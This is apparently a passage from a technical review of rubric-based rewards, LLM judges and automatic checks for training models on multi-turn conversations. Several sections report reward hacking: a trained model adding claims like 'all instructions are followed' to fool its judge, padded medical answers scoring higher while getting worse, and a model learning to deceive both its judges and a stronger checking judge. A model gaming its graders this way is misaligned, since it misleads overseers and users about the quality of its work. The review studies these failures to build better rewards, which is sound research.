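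A developer could avoid mismatched rubrics by keeping the history fixed and training the model only on its last reply, but the model would then get no practice at dealing with its own earlier mistakes. Error-free histories may also inflate scores on later turns, as Gosai and colleagues suspected their recordings did. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of models that call software functions, lists the same effect as a limitation but does not measure it.

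Fixed histories are still useful. When *TurnWise* replaced the earlier replies in its test with those of a weaker model, the scores changed but the ranking of the models usually did not. The paper also reports training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 10,000 conversations whose user messages a language model had written in advance. The model's win rate against its own single-prompt responses rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on a test of following single instructions fell from 81.3 to 76.7. Fixed conversations can therefore teach a model something about holding conversations, without the expense of a simulated user who reacts to every reply.

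### Finding the turn that caused the failure

One verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show which reply was responsible. If Ana's conversation fails because of the almond cake, and training gives every reply the same reward, the model also becomes less likely to suggest the lentil stew, which was fine. Over many conversations this should even out, since good replies tend to appear in conversations that succeed. But the other replies add noise, so the model probably needs more conversations to learn the same thing.

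Li and colleagues ran an experiment to find the responsible turns. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and had the model write its later replies again. They did this separately for every earlier reply, which took 1,472 replays.

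In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the result. In 100 of those, replacing any one of several replies helped, so there was often no single mistake to blame. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. The distance between a reply and the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of replacing it (a correlation of −0.005), so a developer can't assume the most recent reply is at fault.

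Some of these improvements may have been luck, because the researchers selected conversations that had gone badly and made about six new attempts at each. A few would probably have gone better anyway. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. The method also keeps the user's messages unchanged, although a real user might have responded differently to a different reply. The experiment is good evidence that the important turns are hard to find, but weaker evidence about any particular turn.

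This scoring would also take a lot of compute in training. At about six replays per conversation, a run with 12,800 conversations would need nearly 80,000 replays, each with several new replies. Human labels would be hard to use instead, because the clinicians in *DistressBench* barely agreed on which turns were good. Some training methods have a model or a simple rule score each turn.

### The cost of reading the history again

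A judge that scores each turn needs the earlier turns as context. If it rereads them every time, the total amount of text it reads grows much faster than the length of the conversation. For example, a conversation might have 20 turns of 200 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read text). A judge that reads the whole conversation once reads 4,000 tokens. If it scores every turn separately, it reads 200 tokens for the first turn, 400 for the second and so on up to 4,000 for the last, a total of 42,000.

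For *n* turns of *t* tokens, the total is *t* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With 40 turns, a single reading takes 8,000 tokens and turn-by-turn judging takes 164,000. If the judge evaluates only the model's ten replies in the 20-turn conversation, it reads 22,000 tokens. A separate call for each criterion would multiply these figures by the number of criteria.

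This calculation covers one way of using a judge, and the bill may rise more slowly than the number of tokens. Many providers charge less when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, and RAND's costs already include such a discount. A judge can also read a conversation once and score every turn. *RubricEM* does this for the stages of a research task, and the researchers estimate that it costs 60% to 70% less than resending the transcript for each criterion. But the judge has then read the end of the conversation before it scores the early turns, so it might criticise a reasonable reply because of something the user revealed only later.

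### Errors that training can find

Reward hacking remains a problem even when grading is cheap. Training experiments with rubric rewards provide direct evidence of it, and tests of the judges also show the kinds of mistakes that make it possible.

Rao and Callison-Burch took the judge from their training run and tested it on 100 chatbot responses that a language model had written and labelled. It judged factual accuracy correctly for 87 of them but approved 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones. A model trained with this judge would get full marks for accuracy on responses like those 11, and it could learn to make the kinds of mistakes that the judge misses.

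The judge was even worse at recognising excessive length. It identified only 2 of the 14 responses labelled as too long and called 11 of the other 12 just right. Some of these mistakes may be matters of taste, because a second set of labels for half of the responses agreed only moderately with the first on length (kappa = 0.51). The model in the training run did not exploit this weakness at first. The best-scoring version's responses to the 81 test requests were a third shorter than those from the start of training.

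The choice of judge can change the result of training even when the rubrics stay the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the trained models' scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) argues that researchers should test judges by how much they improve a model, as well as by how accurately they grade. That test is more relevant for a judge that will supply rewards, but doing it through training requires a separate run for each judge.

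## Experiments that train models on rubric scores

The *Autorubric* run used each response's rubric score as its reward. This requires a rule for combining several verdicts into one number, and the choice of rule affects what the model learns.

### From verdicts to a reward

A judge usually gives each criterion a 1 if the response meets it and a 0 if it doesn't. The standard formula multiplies each verdict *c* by the criterion's weight *w*, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

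reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Suppose the rubric for Ana's dessert has one essential, one important and one optional criterion. The weights below for those categories come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Weight | Large almond cake | Fruit tart for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no nuts | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Serves six | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
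| Can be made the day before | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tart is too small and the cake could put a guest in hospital, but both earn (1.0 / 2.0) = 0.5.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO, which takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for all responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If the model's only other response suggests a small walnut cake that keeps overnight, that response gets a reward of 0.15 and the average is 0.38. The almond cake and the tart then each get +0.71 and the walnut cake gets −1.41, so the model becomes more likely to suggest the almond cake. A larger weight on the nut criterion would break the tie, but in a long rubric the minor criteria can still add up to more than the one that matters.

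### Rubrics written from reference answers

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI published a method for using reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can't check. Human-written rubrics were scarce, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write them. The model received a question and a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge, and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the essential criteria were the right formula and a recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. The researchers made rubrics this way for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones.

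They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote 16 responses to each question for GPT-4o-mini to judge. In one version, code computed the weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. In the baselines, the same judge rated responses without a rubric, either with or without the reference answer. All the training used single responses, and the researchers left dialogue to future work.

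The version with a single score did best. Compared with training on ratings made without a rubric or reference, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well.

In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The model still wrote only one response to each.

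| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points on their own, and together they added 12. According to the paper, even the weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. More importantly, machine-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', provided the model writing them had a good answer to work from. But in a live conversation, there is usually no reference answer for the situation the model's earlier replies have created.

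Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference. The score was 37.2% with the importance labels and 38.8% without them. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which describe errors to avoid, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfall criteria are hard for a language model to write because it has to anticipate how another model will fail.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the final HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to suit this judge would have scored well on both. The GPQA result is better evidence because its questions have fixed answers, but the gain was much smaller than on HealthBench.

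### Training on the last response of a conversation

He and colleagues used rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on instructions that can span several turns. Human experts wrote the prompts, but writing a rubric for every training prompt would have taken too long, so the researchers used several thousand expert examples to train a copy of the model to write rubrics. This training raised the copy's F1 score from 0.639 to 0.790, measured against human-written rubrics for other prompts.

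They trained another copy as the judge, which they call a verifier. It first learned to imitate human graders' marks and explanations for each criterion on about 5,000 prompts. It then trained on about 14,000 more, where it was rewarded for the share of criteria on which it agreed with the human grader. Its F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

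A response received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, which is stricter than a weighted sum. Both of Ana's desserts would have scored 0. The rubrics and the training covered only the last response in each conversation.

After training, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.0% to 56.4% on dialogues with instructions from earlier turns, and from 42.4% to 51.5% on those with a system prompt. On MultiChallenge, it rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. By Wang's estimate for models that answer the same items, the gain on the 736 multi-turn dialogues is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on MultiChallenge is only about one standard error and could well be due to chance. o3-mini graded these tests but had not supplied the rewards.

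He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which lowered the average over the benchmark's three categories from 58.1% to 53.6%. Errors in their results table make it hard to tell how the multi-turn score changed. Under this reward, the table lists 64.4% for multi-turn dialogues and 49.8% for single requests, the reverse of the usual order, and the two numbers may have been swapped. The scores for a mixture of the two rewards also don't average to the printed total.

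Early in training, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which could mislead the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against this kind of self-praise and one against responses that stop mid-sentence. Based on reading examples, they say this solved the problem, though the fix depended on their noticing the self-praise first.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, relied less on a judge by using instructions that code can check. Following these instructions takes some reasoning. For example, if a user asks for as many paragraphs as there are planets in the solar system, the model has to infer that it should write eight, and a program can count them. In the multi-turn data, either a system prompt gives the instructions or the user adds more at each turn, with newer ones taking priority.

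The main reward for a conversation is the share of all checks that the last response passes. If the response passes five of six code checks and one of two rubric items graded by a language model, the reward is 6/8, or 0.75. The model can receive extra reward for sound reasoning and for beating a stronger model's response.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples that showed each step of the reasoning. They also tested each kind of training alone. The table shows MultiChallenge scores for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

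| Model size | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 33.0% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion | 37.0% | 36.5% | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| 32 billion | 44.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% | 57.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone did not raise MultiChallenge scores at any model size, although the paper says it improved on the untrained models. It added 3 to 5 points when applied after fine-tuning. The researchers think it failed alone because the untrained models rarely produced good reasoning for the reward to reinforce. On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps to a system prompt over a whole dialogue, reinforcement learning alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 50.4% to 57.6%. Training on the last response in a conversation can therefore improve behaviour over the whole conversation, at least when the test resembles the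 training data.

### Machine-written criteria for real chats

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, built a benchmark with no human-written criteria. They took 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, about half with more than one turn. GPT-5.2 read each chat and three strong models' responses to its last message, then wrote criteria for judging other responses. It wrote 12,920 criteria, or about 13 per chat.

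The researchers then had 16 models respond and three judges from different companies mark every criterion. They deleted criteria that every model passed or every model failed, according to at least two of the judges. They also deleted those that the two best models failed and the worst model passed, because such a criterion probably rewards the wrong thing. Finally, they had one judge mark the same responses three times and deleted any criterion on which its verdict changed. In all, they deleted 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%.

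With the remaining criteria, the three judges ranked all 16 models in the same order. When they instead gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most agreed on only seven of the 16 ranks. The rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.986 between judges. With the unfiltered criteria, the judges agreed on 14 of the 16 ranks, so most of the improvement came from asking yes/no questions.

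Malaquias Junior and colleagues also report that filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. Most of the increase comes from how scores are calculated. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it meets, so deleting a criterion that every model passes leaves the difference between two models' totals unchanged but divides it by a smaller number. If none of the deleted criteria had separated the models, cutting the criteria from 12,920 to 8,408 would have widened every gap by 54%.

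The researchers suggest that such criteria could supply rewards, but they did not train a model. Their tests compare judges with one another, so a criterion that all three judges misapply in the same way would pass these tests. The filters could also cause trouble in training because they remove criteria that all 16 models pass. Such a criterion is useless for ranking the models, but it could still stop a model from getting worse. For example, if every model writes in Portuguese and the researchers delete the criterion that requires it, a model in training would lose no reward by switching to English.

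*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) provides some evidence that machine-written rubrics can at least help in choosing between responses. A language model wrote a rubric for each of 18 tasks, and another model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric. When a judge picked the answer that scored highest on the rubric, that answer was dishonest 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. In five of the 18 tasks (27.8%), all five answers were dishonest, so the judge apparently found an honest answer whenever there was one. The study did not test training, where thousands of steps would put a rubric under much more optimisation pressure than a choice among five answers.

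### A new rubric at every turn

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) sort rubric methods by where the criteria come from. Some use fixed principles for every prompt, some write a rubric for each prompt, and some revise the criteria as the model changes. In a long conversation, the right criteria can also change from one turn to the next. Someone whose partner has just left may want comfort at first and practical advice half an hour later.

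Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write a new rubric before each reply in emotional-support conversations. The rubric always covers understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward, but the specific criteria and the weights of these three parts depend on the conversation so far.

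Suppose a reply scores 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for feelings and 0.2 for moving forward. If the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its weighted total is 0.68. Later in the conversation, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the same reply would total 0.40.

The rubric writer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was trained first on 1,500 example rubrics and then on 2,800 pairs of responses that people had compared. In the second stage, it received a higher reward when its rubric favoured the response that people had preferred. Rewards based on its rubrics still sometimes favour the wrong response. On 166 new pairs, the rubrics scored the preferred response higher 59.4% of the time and lower 29.1% of the time, with ties in the rest.

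Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight-turn conversations with a simulated user. Unlike the other experiments in this section, this one trained the model on every reply in the conversation. Each rubric is written for the conversation so far, which avoids the mismatch between a fixed rubric and a live conversation. Each reply also gets its own score, so a good reply does not lose reward because of a bad one elsewhere.

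The gains were large on tests with simulated users. On SentientBench, the new method scored 91.4 out of 100, compared with 79.0 for the best earlier method. Replacing the changing criteria with six fixed ones lowered the new method's score to 41.6, though a better set of fixed criteria might have lowered it less. Giving the three parts equal weights lowered the score to 64.2.

The size of the gain depended on the judge. On EMPA, another test of emotional support, the improvement over the best earlier method was 55 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge (from 28.1 to 83.5), but 13 points with GPT-5.5 (from 25.4 to 38.4). None of the three judges in the final tests had supplied the rewards, although one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is closely related to the model that had.

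Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology also preferred the new method. In blind comparisons of replies from three trained models, they chose the new model's reply 51.5% of the time and the other two models' replies 23.9% and 24.6% of the time. They judged replies at sampled points in conversations, so this does not show that people would prefer the model across a whole conversation. The rubrics cover empathy, and none of their three parts specifically penalises a reply that contradicts an earlier one.

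### Fewer questions for the judge

Writing and applying a new rubric at each turn requires a lot of judging. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information from each verdict. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, comes from educational testing, where a student's result depends on which questions they got right as well as how many.

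Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates its predictions. The probability that a response of quality *z* meets the criterion is Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the most probable value of *z* given all the verdicts and a prior assumption that most responses are close to average.

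This can break ties like the one between Ana's desserts. Using only the criteria about nuts and size, we can assume that nearly every response avoids nuts (*b* = −2) and that an average one has an even chance of serving six (*b* = 0). With *a* = 1 for both and a standard normal prior, the nut-free tart gets a quality of −0.43 and the almond cake −0.62. The cake scores lower because failing an easy criterion is a strong sign of a poor response.

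But the method doesn't account for how dangerous each failure is. If the criterion "avoids nuts" had a difficulty of 0 and "serves six" a difficulty of −2, the almond cake would get the higher reward. The reward measures how much a verdict reveals about general quality, not how much the criterion matters to the user. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, but safety and portion size may have little to do with each other.

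Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on single responses, mostly to medical and scientific questions. Across four datasets, it met an average of 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than a model trained on ordinary weighted sums. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from one training run, so the method may not produce better models in general.

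The savings in judge requests and training time are more convincing. The method chooses which criterion to check next by estimating which verdict would be most informative. Checking half of the criteria this way gave about the same final score as checking all of them and using weighted sums. With weighted sums and a random half of the criteria, the score fell by 2.3 points. On the medical and scientific data, the method cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29%. Many verdicts are redundant because all eight responses to a prompt get the same verdict on 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model.

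### When higher scores mean worse answers

All of these methods assume that a higher rubric score means a better response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Reward hacking happens when training increases the part that comes from bias. It has happened often in the controlled experiments so far, which train models on single responses, mainly to medical and scientific questions.

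In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the model's new credits for meeting rubric criteria the whole panel rejected.

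The share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. A common mistake was to pass a response that met only part of a criterion. Given the criterion "contains no nuts and serves six", for example, a judge might pass an almond cake that serves six. HealthBench scores kept rising with the stronger judge, but with the weak judge they peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of their gain. The weak judge is the same model that Gunjal and colleagues used for their rewards.

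A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Panel members who had the rubric preferred the responses of the medical model trained with this judge to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

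Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding something. This fits the difficulty Gunjal and colleagues had with pitfalls. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the panel consists of language models, which may miss some of the same things as the judges.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the weighted sum is part of the problem. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, and its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'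 criteria for the case.

The incentive to name items without discussing them was visible before any training. When the researchers added one such mention to the untrained model's answers, the reward rose by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

They then grouped related criteria, without changing their wording, and rewarded a response for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its reward, such as a delay in getting urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The all-or-nothing reward that He and colleagues used is the extreme case, because it treats the whole rubric as one group. Its disadvantage is that a model learns nothing from a prompt if all of its responses fail.

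The medical results don't hold for every subject. The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and asked two judges to compare the responses without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

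The gains clearly held in writing. In dialogue, they held when DeepSeek was the judge, but GPT-5.6-luna only slightly preferred the trained model. In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions, so the choice of an "independent" judge can decide whether a training run looks like a success. For dialogue, fine-tuning on example responses worked better than training on rubrics. It raised the model's score on a separate dialogue benchmark from 12.9 to 21.6, compared with 17.3 for training on weighted sums.

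In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. When training used all the criteria, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on a science benchmark peaked at around step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. Ignoring half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. The peak scores were similar with both methods, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than ignoring criteria did.

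Finding the peak normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect it. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, while the weak judge's score did not reveal the peak.

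Some gains still appear when different judges score the answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes training a model to retrieve information. Two judges that had not supplied the reward and did not see the rubric compared the resulting answers with reference answers, and both found an improvement. The reference answers probably made the judges less likely to mistake padding for quality.

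*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that in one experiment, a model trained with judges that reason before they answer learned to write responses that deceived both those judges and the stronger judge meant to expose it. Agreement between language models therefore can't fully replace human grading, but in most of these experiments, people didn't grade the trained models. The main exception is the comparison by Huang and colleagues' 15 annotators.

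## Automatic checks for contradiction, forgetting and drift

Rubric rewards usually depend on a language model's judgement of each response, but a program can check some requirements instead. For example, it can count words when a user wants every answer to be under 100 words, or compare a response with the correct answer when a task has only one.

### Instructions that code can check

Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark, applies this idea to conversations. It has 4,501 dialogues in eight languages, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). Its makers expanded single English requests into several turns and then translated them. The instructions concern style and format. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) explains that they accumulate from turn to turn, and the model has to keep following all of them.

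*MMMT-IF* (2024) is a similar benchmark for conversations about images. One of its measures, much like the main reward in *ImpRIF*, is the share of the instructions given so far that a reply follows. The people who wrote the benchmark's reference answers followed 94% of the instructions on average.

Scores on such tests can fall in later turns because there are more instructions to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* found that models did worse as the number of instructions grew, both in a single prompt and when the user added them turn by turn. A lower score in the third turn is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten instructions from the first.

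These checks take very little compute and always give the same result for the same text, so they make convenient rewards. But they cover only what code can recognise. A program that searches Ana's dessert recipe for the word "nuts" would pass an almond cake and might fail a fruit tart because its recipe says "contains no nuts".

### One task spread over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) turned existing single-prompt tasks into conversations. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take him to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the conversation, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one at a time, and may mention the melting last. A model that answers before learning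 about the melting would give three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given all the pieces, and at each turn it chooses the one that fits best and rewords it. It also sorts the tested model's replies into types, such as a question or an attempted answer, and extracts any answer for scoring. The conversation ends when an answer is right or there are no pieces left, so the tested model may get several attempts. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations and found mistakes by GPT-4o-mini in fewer than 5%, and mistakes that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

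Four of the study's six tasks have results that are right or wrong: Python code, database queries, function calls and maths. The researchers score table captions by their overlap with a reference, but they still rely on an LLM judge for summaries.

Each model received every task in three forms: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and one piece per message. The second form shows whether the rewording made the task harder. The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the study.

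| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Function calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. This is a relative fall, so a drop from 90 to 55 counts as 39%. When all the pieces came in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the loss.

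The test is also cheap to run. More than 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000, or roughly two cents each. Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of human work, or less than two minutes per item, compared with 73.6 minutes for a MultiChallenge item. Most of the saving comes from reusing benchmarks that already had answers.

### Less able or less reliable

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each form to measure a model's ability separately from its consistency. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the pieces came one at a time, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that models mainly become less reliable.

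Their measures favour this conclusion because every score on a pass/fail task is either 0 or 100. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that succeeds in all ten. A fall from ten successes to two therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. A safer conclusion is that models can often still solve a task that arrives in pieces, but fail at it much more often than when it arrives all at once.

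Unreliability was still about 30 points even with the randomness setting at zero for both the model and the simulated user. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The researchers suggest that models answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their first attempts. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar test on question answering. In one set-up, 44.2% of replies were attempted answers and 40.7% were requests for clarification. Some of those attempts would have come after the model had all the facts, so the 44.2% figure doesn't show how many were premature.

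Two experiments suggest that neither the scattered information nor the model's earlier replies explain the whole drop. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o recovered only about half of its loss, presumably because its earlier replies still interfered. But when Li and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in similar conversations with "Acknowledged", the average score barely rose. Repeating all the pieces so far in each message, which a real product could do, recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's.

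The drop also depends on the task. Scores did not fall when the same two models translated a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time. Earlier translations stay valid when new sentences arrive, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

The test catches forgetting only if it spoils the answer. A model that says three hours and then five passes, as does one that asked about melting before it answered. The test doesn't penalise digressions or contradictions in the explanations. The simulated user never makes a mistake or changes its mind, and it always supplies all the facts in the end. The main tasks are also analytical and in English. There is no answer key for Ana's menu, so a test of this kind couldn't grade it.

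### Newer models and training on known answers

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the new figure is measured against performance with all the pieces in one message, while the 39% was measured against performance with the original instruction, so the improvement may be slightly larger or smaller than it looks.

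Real conversations can show a similar decline, but the cause is harder to identify. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' real follow-up questions, and GPT-5's average score from an LLM judge fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. The follow-up questions may simply have been harder, a problem Laban and colleagues avoid by giving the model the same task in each form.

Known answers also make rewards easy to compute, and several groups have trained models on tasks split into pieces. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, automated the splitting, which saves hours of manual work. They used elementary maths problems to train a model to keep a short running summary instead of rereading a growing history. The model improved on those problems, and also on harder maths and questions about long documents, neither of which it had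 trained on.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) addresses models' habit of answering too early by rewarding them for correct answers and for holding back when a question can't yet be answered. Performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate at which the model rightly held back rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

The training in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed between 75% and 100% of the gap in maths scores between giving models all the pieces of a problem at once and giving them one at a time. On database queries, five models that had scored between 25 and 40 with one piece per message scored between 51 and 82 after training. Training also made the smallest model worse at single prompts.

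These are some of the clearest improvements from any automatic signal for conversations, and an answer key is harder to game than a judge. But the models were trained and tested on the same kind of conversation, in which a cooperative user reveals a solvable task, so the results don't show that the models became less likely to contradict themselves in ordinary chat.

### Comparing new statements with old ones

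Ordinary chats have no reference answers, but a program can still compare a model's statements with its earlier ones. *SKG-Eval* does this with a semantic knowledge graph, a network of concepts, such as "skipping breakfast" and "metabolism", and the relations between them.

A small language model first breaks each reply into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "skipping breakfast / slows / metabolism". It labels each statement as a fact, advice or a hypothetical, and marks whether the relation can have only one true object, as with a birthplace, or several.

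A program then adds the statements to the graph. It uses embedding similarity, the measure that did well in UPHELD, to merge different wordings for the same subject. This lets it find an earlier claim even if the model now phrases it differently.

Next, it compares each new statement with earlier ones about the same thing. Its rules cover a negation in only one of the two statements, opposite verbs such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers, and different values where only one can be true. The last rule covers a looser mismatch in meaning. Each match has a confidence, such as 0.95 for a negation and 0.92 for a number, and the reply's logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence.

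Before comparing, the program exempts changes the user asked for. If the user writes "Please change the slogan", it leaves the old slogan out of the comparison for that turn. It recognises these requests by words such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead".

The score for an ordinary reply is a weighted sum of its relevance to the user's message (0.5), connection to the earlier conversation (0.2) and logic (0.3). If the logic score is below 0.60, the total can't exceed 0.40, so the reply fails to reach the pass mark of 0.60.

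In the paper's main example, the assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism. It then says that skipping breakfast triggers a "conservation mode", and in the third turn that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel. In the fourth, it says that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate. The program matches "metabolic rate" with "metabolism" and finds a negation in only one of the two statements, so the logic score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The reply is relevant (0.80) and fully connected to the conversation (1), which gives

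0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

Because of the cap, the reply scores 0.40 and fails, when the contradiction would otherwise have passed. The program also reports which two statements conflict and which rule found the conflict, so a person can check the verdict.

In the third turn, the remark about carbohydrates contradicts nothing, but its logic score is 0.55. The paper reports the reply as passing, although its own rule would cap the score at 0.40. The lowest confidence that any rule assigns is 0.45, so the logic score is at most 0.55 whenever a rule finds anything. The method as published therefore fails a reply for a weakly suspected contradiction as well as for a clear one.

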